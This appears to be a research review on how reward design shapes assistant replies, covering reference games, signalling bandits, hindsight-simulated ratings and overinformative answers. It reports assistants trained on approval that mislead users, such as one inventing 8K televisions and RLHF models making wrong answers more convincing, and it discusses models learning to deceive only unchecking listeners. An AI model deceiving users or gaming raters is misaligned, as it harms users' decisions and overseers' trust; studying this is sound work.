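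The redundant words did help a separate machine listener. In games where the shape alone identified the target, it chose correctly 87.6 per cent of the time with the speaker that reasoned about a listener and 85.3 per cent of the time with the other speaker. But this listener had the same design as the internal one, so it probably had similar trouble with ellipses, and people may not need the same help.

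Whether a model learns to add redundant words also depends on how its reward treats the listener's uncertainty. Suppose a simulated listener gives the right cup a probability of 0.90 after "the cup" and 0.95 after "the blue cup", and always picks the likeliest object. It is correct both times, so the rule in *Success and Cost* selects the shorter phrase, "the cup". Fang and colleagues' speaker would gain log 0.95 − log 0.90, or about 0.054, from adding the colour and lose only 0.01 for the extra word, so it would say "the blue cup". The colour prevents some mistakes if people are just as unsure after "the cup", but if they are already certain, the model has learned a habit that looks human and helps only the simulated listener.

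## Which listener outcome to reward, and how long to wait for it

When a listener has to pick one object out of four, a developer can see at once whether the description worked. Advice is harder to judge. Suppose a shop sells three cups, one plain white and two with gold rims, and a customer asks an assistant which to buy. She washes everything in a dishwasher, which would wear the gold off. The assistant could tell her to buy the white one, with or without the reason, or it could wrongly assure her that all three are dishwasher-safe. The results might look like this:

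| Possible reward | "Buy the white one" | The same, with the reason | "They're all dishwasher-safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cup today | Yes | Yes | Only if she happens to like the white one |
| Speed | Fastest | A little slower | Slower, since she still has to choose |
| True beliefs | Learns nothing about gold rims | Knows why gold rims are a problem | Wrong about two of the cups |
| Buying plates next month | No better than before | Avoids gold rims | May buy gold-rimmed plates |
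| Satisfaction in the shop | Fair | Good | Possibly the highest |

A developer who checks only today's purchase can't tell whether the reason was worth including. If the developer also rewards speed, that will train the assistant to leave the reason out. The false answer might earn the best rating if the customer rates it before she runs the dishwasher.

### The next choice and later ones

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game called signalling bandits, in which these goals can conflict. The game has nine objects, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while a circle is worth 1, a triangle 0 and a square −1. An object's value is the sum of the two, so a green circle is worth 3 points and a blue square −3.

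In each round the listener chooses one of three objects without knowing what any colour or shape is worth. The speaker knows, and can send one message that gives a value from −2 to 2 for a single colour or shape. The message doesn't have to be true. The listener believes it, and assumes that everything else is worth 0 on average. She then picks each object with a probability proportional to

e^(3 × the value she expects).

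Suppose she has to choose between a red circle (worth 1), a red triangle (0) and a blue square (−3). If the speaker truthfully says that circles are worth 1, the circle gets a weight of e³, or about 20.1, and the others get 1 each. She picks the circle with probability 20.1 / 22.1 = 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.045. Her expected reward is 0.91 × 1 + 0.045 × 0 + 0.045 × (−3), or about 0.77.

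The table compares this message with four others. The last column gives the average reward if she kept the same belief for all 84 possible sets of three objects.

| Message | True? | Picks the red circle | Reward this round | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles are worth 1 | Yes | 91% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Circles are worth 2 | No | 99.5% | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Blue is worth −2 | Yes | 50% | 0.50 | 0.96 |
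| Red is worth 2 | No | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Green is worth 2 | Yes | 33% | −0.67 | 1.28 |

The most useful message in this round is false. The messages about blue and red have the same effect on this choice, but only the true one helps later. Knowing that green is worth 2 would help most across all the sets, but it doesn't help here because nothing is green. Exaggerating the value of circles does no harm on average, because it makes this rather erratic listener act more consistently on a roughly correct belief.

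Sumers and colleagues simulated three kinds of speaker. The truthful speaker wants the listener's beliefs to be accurate, and picks a true message at random because all of them are equally informative. The action speaker decides which object is best and tries to get the listener to pick it. The combined speaker tries to raise the listener's expected reward, taking into account everything she might pick. The researchers also tested versions of the last two that planned for all nine objects at once instead of the three in view:

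| Speaker | True messages | Best object picked | Reward this round | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 100% | 50% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| Action, planning for all nine | 44% | 57% | – | 0.748 |
| Combined, planning for all nine | 53% | 63% | – | 0.949 |

Compared with the truthful speaker, the action speaker more than doubled the listener's reward in the current round but left her slightly worse prepared for other choices. The combined speaker did best in the current round, and on other choices it fell between the other two.

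That shortfall is small, and it depends on the simulated speakers sometimes sending a message that was not their best. When they always sent their best, the action and combined speakers scored 0.690 and 0.710 over all sets, well above the truthful speaker. The truthful speaker also sets a low standard, since it is as likely to mention that red is worth nothing as that green is worth 2.

Planning further ahead has a much larger effect. A combined speaker that planned for all nine objects and always sent its best message said only that green was worth 2, which gave the listener an average of 1.28. This message was true, although nothing in the speaker's goal rewarded truth. The study had no human players, so it shows what follows from these goals but not how people would respond to such speakers.

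### Ratings before and after the consequences

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated the advice. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

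They tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task the user had a requirement and could choose one of three options or none. The assistant could see every option's features, but the user had to ask about them. A large language model played the user, made a choice and rated which of two conversations was better. It gave this rating either straight after choosing (immediate feedback) or after being told something about the result (hindsight), such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it needed. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

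The researchers measured how well each choice really turned out by its utility:

- 0 if the user bought nothing;
- −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions were suitable, at $800 and $1,000, buying the dearer one would score 0.8.

As training on immediate feedback continued, simulated users became more satisfied but their utility fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but this assistant told the user that two did. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

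The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and assigned half of the people to each assistant. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
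|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. Those ratings did not correlate significantly with utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other one, so people's first impressions may be a better guide to utility when the assistant is honest with them.

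The difference in utility is large, but the experiment was simple. It used ten scenarios with prewritten replies, and each product either met the requirement or didn't. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect whether the assistant had talked them out of a good product. An assistant that discouraged every purchase would have had a utility of 0, which is better than −0.16.

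The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, a model trained with hindsight on the shopping task alone scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

### Answers that people cannot check

Some raters can look for evidence before they judge but run out of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards designed to resemble human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program.

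Training raised the share of answers and programs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how many were correct. It also made the wrong ones more convincing. For the stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that people wrote for them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

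*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later reported two problems with the story experiments. The reward models had never seen the stories, and the model in training saw extracts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions had no clear answer in them. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but had little chance to reward correct ones. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the reward models with full stories, a newer language model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, but they did not repeat the human study.

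In reply to a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had made the supervision flawed on purpose, because real judges often have no time to check a long text. That is true of some judges, but it doesn't explain why a developer would also hide most of the story from the model. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary training on approval misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that such training creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' own feedback has had this effect in deployed products.

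A developer could try to reward true beliefs directly, but a listener's confidence is a poor measure of them. Steyvers and colleagues found this with longer explanations, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result. In that study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

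It would be better to reward confidence that matches the facts. One standard score is

1 − (confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 60 per cent of the time. A listener who is always 90 per cent confident scores 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67 on average, while one who is always 60 per cent confident scores 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. She would score higher still if she trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones.

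Assistants have information that could help a listener tell right answers from wrong ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models assigned a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59 to 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's probability, people's confidence was closer to how often the answers were right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers were reanalysing answers they had already collected and did not test an assistant that adjusts its wording as it goes.

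### One robot and three rewards

Developers of a public service often settle for measures they can record on the spot. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) compared three such measures in *What you reward is what you learn*, using a small talking robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robot spoke slowly, normally or fast, and gave either concise or detailed answers.

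The researchers ran the same learning program separately with each of three rewards: the visitor rating the conversation at least 6 out of 7, the conversation ending with thanks or a goodbye, and the conversation lasting at least two turns. The program used Thompson sampling. It counted the successes and failures of each speaking style, and before every conversation it drew a plausible success rate for each style from those counts and used the style with the highest draw. It therefore used successful styles more often but still occasionally used ones it had rarely tried.

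Visitors' ratings favoured a normal speed. Normal-concise had the highest success rate, at 63.3 per cent, although the program used normal-detailed in half of the conversations because it had done better early on. The other two rewards gave these success rates, with the number of conversations in brackets:

| Style | Ended with thanks or a goodbye | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 33% (96) | 60% (198) |
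| Slow, detailed | 0% (9) | 25% (8) |
| Normal, concise | 39% (148) | 56% (99) |
| Normal, detailed | 36% (105) | 50% (18) |
| Fast, concise | 39% (114) | 44% (27) |
| Fast, detailed | 0% (8) | 60% (117) |

The two outcomes differ most clearly for fast, detailed answers, which never led to a goodbye in eight conversations but were among the best at keeping people talking. Eight is a small sample, but a style that led to a goodbye 39 per cent of the time would fail to do so eight times in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. Most of the other differences between the leading styles are small enough to be due to chance.

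Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers prevent a clean ending by dragging the conversation out. But at normal speed, detailed answers led to a goodbye almost as often as concise ones, so detail alone can't be the reason. A second turn is also ambiguous, since a visitor may ask another question out of interest or because she didn't understand the answer.

None of the three rewards measured whether visitors found the shop they were looking for. For visitors who had asked for directions, a developer could have checked which way they walked. Song and colleagues propose that later work use slower measures, such as whether people complete their task or come back to the robot.

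### Manipulating the listener

A common objection to outcome rewards is that an assistant can get the right result by manipulating the listener instead of informing her. Models have already learned to exploit simulated listeners in reference games, and people can be exploited too. An assistant might exaggerate or leave out a drawback because that gets the customer to buy the right cup more reliably than an accurate description would.

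The risk of manipulation is greatest when the rewarded outcome is someone else's goal rather than the listener's. A shop that rewards its assistant for sales gives it an incentive to manipulate customers, even if the shop measures sales perfectly. Rewarding the assistant for how well a purchase meets the customer's own needs removes that incentive, but a falsehood can still be the most effective way to help someone with her next choice, as the message "circles are worth 2" shows.

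Rewarding approval doesn't avoid the problem, though. The assistant that made up 8K televisions had learned from immediate ratings, and information about the outcome corrected it. The objection is therefore a reason to choose and protect the outcome carefully, not to go back to asking people whether they liked the answer.

One protection is to require truth as well as results. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, describe a speaker that gives each message the score

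λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty,

where helpfulness is the listener's expected reward, and honesty is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. In the round with the red circle, saying that circles are worth 2 gains about 0.21 in helpfulness over the truth but loses 2 in honesty. The false message scores higher only if λ is above about 0.90. If the points at stake were ten times as valuable and the listener chose in the same way, it would win whenever λ was above 0.48. A weighted penalty therefore gives way when the stakes are high enough, while a strict ban on false statements does not.

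Models can be honest without becoming much less helpful. Liu and colleagues had seven language models play a tour guide in a version of this game with mushrooms. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always gave true advice and were generally helpful, which was possible because every round offered at least one message that was both true and helpful. Several weaker models became more helpful when they reasoned before answering, but also made more false statements. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

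A ban on false statements still allows misleading true ones. The assistant could say that a gold-rimmed cup is the shop's best seller and never mention that it isn't dishwasher-safe. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues propose a speaker that considers the listener's beliefs as well as her actions. A reward based on both could penalize the remark if the customer came away believing the cup was dishwasher-safe, but the developer would have to ask her what she believed.

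Another protection is to wait before measuring. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as a sum of rewards over time,

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …,

up to some final date, where γ is at most 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a gold-rimmed cup gives its owner 1 unit of pleasure on the day she buys it and costs her 0.3 in each later week as the rim wears away. With γ = 1, the total is still 0.1 after three weeks, but it is −0.2 after four. A developer who stops measuring a week too early will reward the wrong advice. If γ is 0.5 per week, the total never falls below 0.7, so waiting longer wouldn't change the verdict.

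Waiting also lets other events affect the result. If one kind of reply leads to 10 percentage points more successes than another on the day, but only 3 points more after several months, a developer needs roughly eleven times as many customers to detect the difference reliably. Simulating outcomes is faster and cheaper. A developer can also simulate what happens after a purchase without giving the simulator the assistant's words, so a false promise can't make the product look better. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

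Neither real nor simulated delay helps if the assistant changes what the customer wants. If it convinces her that a fashionable cup matters more than a durable one, she may still give a high rating after the gold has worn off.

A developer can also train the assistant with varied listeners, so a trick that works on only some of them earns less reward. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.7 from everyone, while a misleading one earns 0.95 from people who can't check it and 0.2 from people who can. The honest reply earns more on average if more than a third of the listeners can check.

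No experiment described here has tested this directly, and Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with differing abilities among their study's limitations. Their results suggest that variety alone would not be enough. Between 71 and 90 per cent of their evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the models had been trained on approval, although all were experienced readers or programmers. The listeners would have to include some with the time and knowledge to catch a wrong answer. The assistant must also be unable to identify those listeners, or it could learn to be honest with them and mislead everyone else.

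## Whether findings about naming objects carry over to answering questions

In most of these experiments, someone had to find one particular object in view, and extra words helped mainly by shortening the search. Someone who asks an assistant a question may be happy with any of several answers. She spends her time reading rather than searching, and she can skip what she doesn't need or ask again if something is missing. An extra sentence in an answer can therefore be useful or useless for reasons that don't apply to naming an object.

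### Answering more than was asked

A bar has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The shortest sufficient answer is "no". In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) asked 162 people to type replies to questions like this one, set in 30 short scenes. Each scene included a close substitute for the missing item, something similar but less suitable, and something unrelated.

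Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) report in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* that only 20 per cent of the replies offered no alternative. About 52 per cent offered only the close substitute, such as the iced coffee. Another 18 per cent mentioned the similar option, sometimes together with the substitute, and 10 per cent listed all the options. Almost nobody offered only the unrelated option.

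In *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins ran a second experiment, with 130 people, that varied the reason for a question to test whether people simply name whatever most resembles the missing item. In one example, someone asks for a blanket, either for a sleepover or to pack a large mirror, and the household can spare a sleeping bag, some bubble wrap, a pillow or a carpet. People's suggestions changed with the purpose, and they chose the item most like the one requested in only about 10 per cent of replies.

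An older study by Herbert Clark, who later ran the card experiment with Wilkes-Gibbs, found something similar in liquor stores. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* recounts that a customer asked employees, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" They were more likely to give the actual price if he had said he wanted to buy some bourbon, and more likely to say just "yes" or "no" if he had said he had $5 to spend.

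These additions look more deliberate than a needless colour word. A speaker can say "blue" just because she notices it, but to suggest bubble wrap she has to think about the mirror. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 50 people to explain why a character had offered a particular substitute, 43 per cent of the explanations mentioned the questioner's goals or wishes. Another 20 per cent mentioned features that suited those goals, and 21 per cent general similarity. People were explaining someone else's answer, so this is only mild evidence of how they choose their own.

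Language models of the time tended to list everything. In the second experiment, GPT-3 did so in 42 per cent of its replies, unless the researchers first showed it how to handle a similar scene:

| Who answered | Best option only | Every option | No option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, shown the reasoning for another scene | 28% | 39% | 0% |
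| GPT-3, shown a good answer for another scene | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, shown both | 45% | 9% | 0% |

After seeing one good answer, GPT-3 chose the best option more often than people did. Rewarding it for matching people's answers would have made it less helpful in those cases. But GPT-3 also offered something irrelevant in 8 per cent of replies, which people almost never did.

Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people list fewer options partly because listing takes effort. Their experiment disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to type every item. The researchers propose a length penalty to make models behave more like people. But a penalty on length alone would favour a bare "no", so the reward must also give credit for an alternative the customer can use.

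### Working out what the customer wants

*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that does this by extending the Rational Speech Act model to questions. It assumes that the customer has a decision to make and asks the question whose answer is most likely to help her make it. The bartender infers from her question what she probably wants, then picks the answer that best balances usefulness and effort.

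Linglib, an online library of formal models in linguistics, gives a simplified version. Each answer receives the score

(1 − β) × informativeness + β × value − c × number of drinks mentioned.

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that a literal-minded listener would assign to what is in stock. Value is how good an outcome the customer can expect, on a scale of 0 to 10, and is based on ratings. For example, people who wanted the missing item rated the close substitute 5.7 on average, the similar option 3.6 and the unrelated one 2.4.

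A customer who asks for iced tea probably wants iced tea, so this version gives that a probability of 5/8. It gives 1/8 each to the possibilities that she would really prefer coffee, soda or wine. The value of offering the coffee is then (5 × 5.69 + 9.52 + 3.96 + 2.55) / 8 = 5.56. With β and c both set to 0.96, the values that best matched people's answers, the scores are:

| Answer | Value | Drinks mentioned | Score |
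|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3.40 | 0 | 3.18 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 5.56 | 1 | 4.32 |
| "No, but we have soda" | 4.24 | 1 | 3.05 |
| "No, but we have Chardonnay" | 3.31 | 1 | 2.17 |
| "No, but we have all three" (naming them) | 7.13 | 3 | 3.97 |

The full list has the highest value because it covers every possibility. It scores below naming only the coffee because of the penalty for mentioning two more drinks, and it would score highest if c were below about 0.78. If c stands for the bartender's effort, an assistant that writes almost without effort should list everything. If c also includes the customer's reading time, the assistant should still choose which drinks to mention. GPT-3's lists would therefore be reasonable if only the effort of writing mattered, but the customer's reading time matters too.

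The simplified version ranks the full list above a plain "no", although people answered "no" twice as often as they gave the full list. The full model predicts 62 per cent for the close substitute, 22 per cent for "no", 14 per cent for the similar option and under 1 per cent for the full list, so it underestimates how often people list everything. Its best-fitting β fell from 0.96 for the drinks to 0.29 for scenes like the one with the blanket. The model can reproduce people's answers once β has been fitted to them, but a developer couldn't use a β fitted to one kind of question for another.

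### When the question contains a mistake

Sometimes the extra information matters more than the answer. Someone whose cupcake icing keeps sliding off may ask how to make it thicker, when it is sliding because the cakes are still warm. Programmers call this an XY problem, in which a person has trouble with X, decides Y is the solution, and asks only about Y.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 such questions. Most are synthetic and draw on how-to articles, while 1,741 come from the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange. The researchers checked whether each reply answered the question as stated, offered a solution to the underlying problem, and identified the mistake. Even the strongest models mostly answered the literal question, scoring 0.75 to 0.92 for that and 0.33 to 0.71 for solving the underlying problem. On the real questions, models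 identified the mistake at most 63 per cent of the time, compared with 79 to 90 per cent for people's answers.

The comparison favours people. The researchers found the real questions by searching for threads that mentioned an XY problem, so a person had already spotted the mistake in each one. They also took the human answers from the highest-scored and accepted replies, which are better than a typical user's. The models' low scores are still informative, because a literal answer to any of these questions would leave the user with the same problem.

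When the models had to choose between a literal answer and one that addressed the real problem, they chose the second up to 84 per cent of the time. They could often pick out a better answer that they did not produce. A developer could have a model compare pairs of its own replies, then train it on the ones it picks. Training it to imitate ordinary instruction-following examples is less promising, because those reward doing exactly what the user asked.

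In a reference game, a person who asks for the blue cup may describe it badly, but the experimenter has already decided that she should get a cup. In the cupcake example, the assistant has to work out what a successful result would be. A reward for brevity would favour the answer "add cornstarch", and a rater who has no cupcakes and no reason to suspect that they are warm might favour it too.

### Questions that may save time later

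An assistant that isn't sure what a user wants can ask. This may save effort later, as it seems to have done for the pairs Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied. But the question adds a turn without answering anything, so it looks inefficient if we judge each reply separately.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared people with GPT-3.5 in three kinds of conversation. They looked at how often each side established common ground, which is what both people in a conversation know and take for granted. For every turn by a supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the same conversation up to that point and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. The figures below are the shares of messages by people and by GPT-3.5, in that order:

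| Conversation | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements such as "I see" | Requests for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9%, 10.8% | 12.9%, 1.1% | 3.1%, 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0%, 11.6% | 16.6%, 5.7% | 3.8%, 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2%, 1.7% | 6.1%, 1.8% | 0.3%, 0% |

Except for follow-up questions in the lessons, GPT-3.5 did much less of all three. But an assistant can also ask too much or at the wrong moment, so the researchers measured whether it asked when people did. They used Cohen's kappa,

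κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. For follow-up questions in emotional support, κ was 0.12. That corresponds to agreement on about 71 per cent of turns, when chance alone would give 67 per cent. Two people choosing independently reached 0.36, so even people often disagree about when to ask.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its share of follow-ups from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent, well above the human rate, but its agreement with people on when to ask follow-ups improved only to 0.26. An instruction can easily make a model ask more questions, but deciding when a question is worth the interruption is harder.

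Preference training seems to make this worse. The researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on examples of good replies and then on preference pairs. The preference stage reduced its follow-up questions from 20 to 16 per cent of messages but increased its acknowledgements and requests for clarification, so the abstract's statement that such training reduces these acts is too broad for this model. The model also agreed less with people about when to use each of the three acts. One possible reason is that 18.4 per cent of the rejected replies in the training data contained a question, against 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones.

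Those preferences were synthetic, so they don't directly show what people dislike. But the researchers also tested Llama models trained on human feedback. Depending on the training method, the three acts became 7 or 12 per cent less frequent, and agreement with people fell by about 40 per cent. A judge who compares single replies sees the drawback of asking a question but not the better answer it leads to two turns later.

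*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared records of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The language models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, while the human assistants did so in 5 per cent. Users restated or corrected their requests in about 23 per cent of their turns with language models and 7 per cent with human assistants.

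Language models and human assistants each asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns. The paper's headline finding, that models were three times less likely than people to ask, compares the models with their users, who asked in 6 per cent of turns. Training a model to imitate the human assistants would not make it ask more often, so the benefit might be limited to cutting the surplus material. The tasks also differed between the collections, which could explain part of any gap.

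To test when models ask clarifying questions, the researchers selected 1,740 opening messages from real conversations. Some were clear, and others were so vague that the user would probably have to explain herself later. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly asked no question for 96 per cent of the clear messages but asked a suitable one for only 2 per cent of the vague ones. Adding a small model that predicted from the first message whether a question was needed raised a Llama model's overall score to 54 per cent, compared with an average of 23 per cent for unaided models. This result is probably inflated because closely related predictors had been used to select the test messages.

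Neither study measured whether more questions would have saved people time. That depends on how likely the assistant is to guess wrong. Suppose a user needs 10 seconds to read and answer a clarifying question, and 60 seconds to read a reply based on a wrong guess and correct it. Asking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above one in six. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure, asking takes 10 seconds and saves only three on average.

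The assistant could also answer both interpretations at once. This is better than asking which one the user meant if clear headings let her find the half she needs in three seconds, but worse if it adds 15 seconds of reading. Some of the 45 per cent of turns that gave too much may have been reasonable for this reason, although a count of surplus material can't show which ones.

### Readers who know different amounts

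Skimming matters even more when the same answer has to serve different people. A reader can skip a paragraph only after seeing that she doesn't need it, while a listener can't skip "blue" in "the blue cup" because she hears it before the noun.

Suppose an assistant tells a programmer to use an XML parser, and could add an explanation of why pattern matching fails. The explanation takes 20 seconds to read and saves a beginner 90 seconds of confusion, but doesn't help an expert. If everyone reads all of it, it saves time overall when more than 22 per cent of readers are beginners. If experts can recognise and skip it in two seconds, it saves time overall even when only 3 per cent are beginners. These figures are invented, and none of the studies in this section compared experts and beginners reading the same answer. But the example shows that layout can matter more than length, since the text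 is equally long in both cases.

Skipping helps only if people skip the right things. People who learn that an assistant pads its answers may stop reading closely, as Rehrig and colleagues suspected their participants did, and miss a warning they need.

An assistant could instead give the short answer and let beginners ask for more. This works for a user who knows she doesn't understand a term. It fails in the cases that Yerukola and colleagues collected, because a user who believes thicker icing will solve her problem has no reason to ask about the temperature of the cakes. The assistant should therefore volunteer what the user doesn't know she is missing, and can more safely leave out what she could easily ask about. The wording of her question may help it decide, since a question that rests on a mistake is evidence that she needs the explanation.

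### Clarity as a published aim

Developers' published guidance also affects how much an assistant says. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of an earlier update, OpenAI said the goal of its style guidance was "clarity and usability", whether the reply is a bulleted list, a snippet of code or a spoken conversation. A reply is usable if someone can act on it, so this goal is closest to rewarding replies for what readers manage to do with them. The same summary describes the default conversational style as warm and empathetic, which is closer to rewarding replies for sounding human or pleasing a rater.

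*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a similar document for Anthropic's Claude models, says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. When training relies on written principles, somebody or something still has to judge whether a reply follows them. A judge who already knows XML may rate a reply as perfectly clear even though a beginner could not use it.
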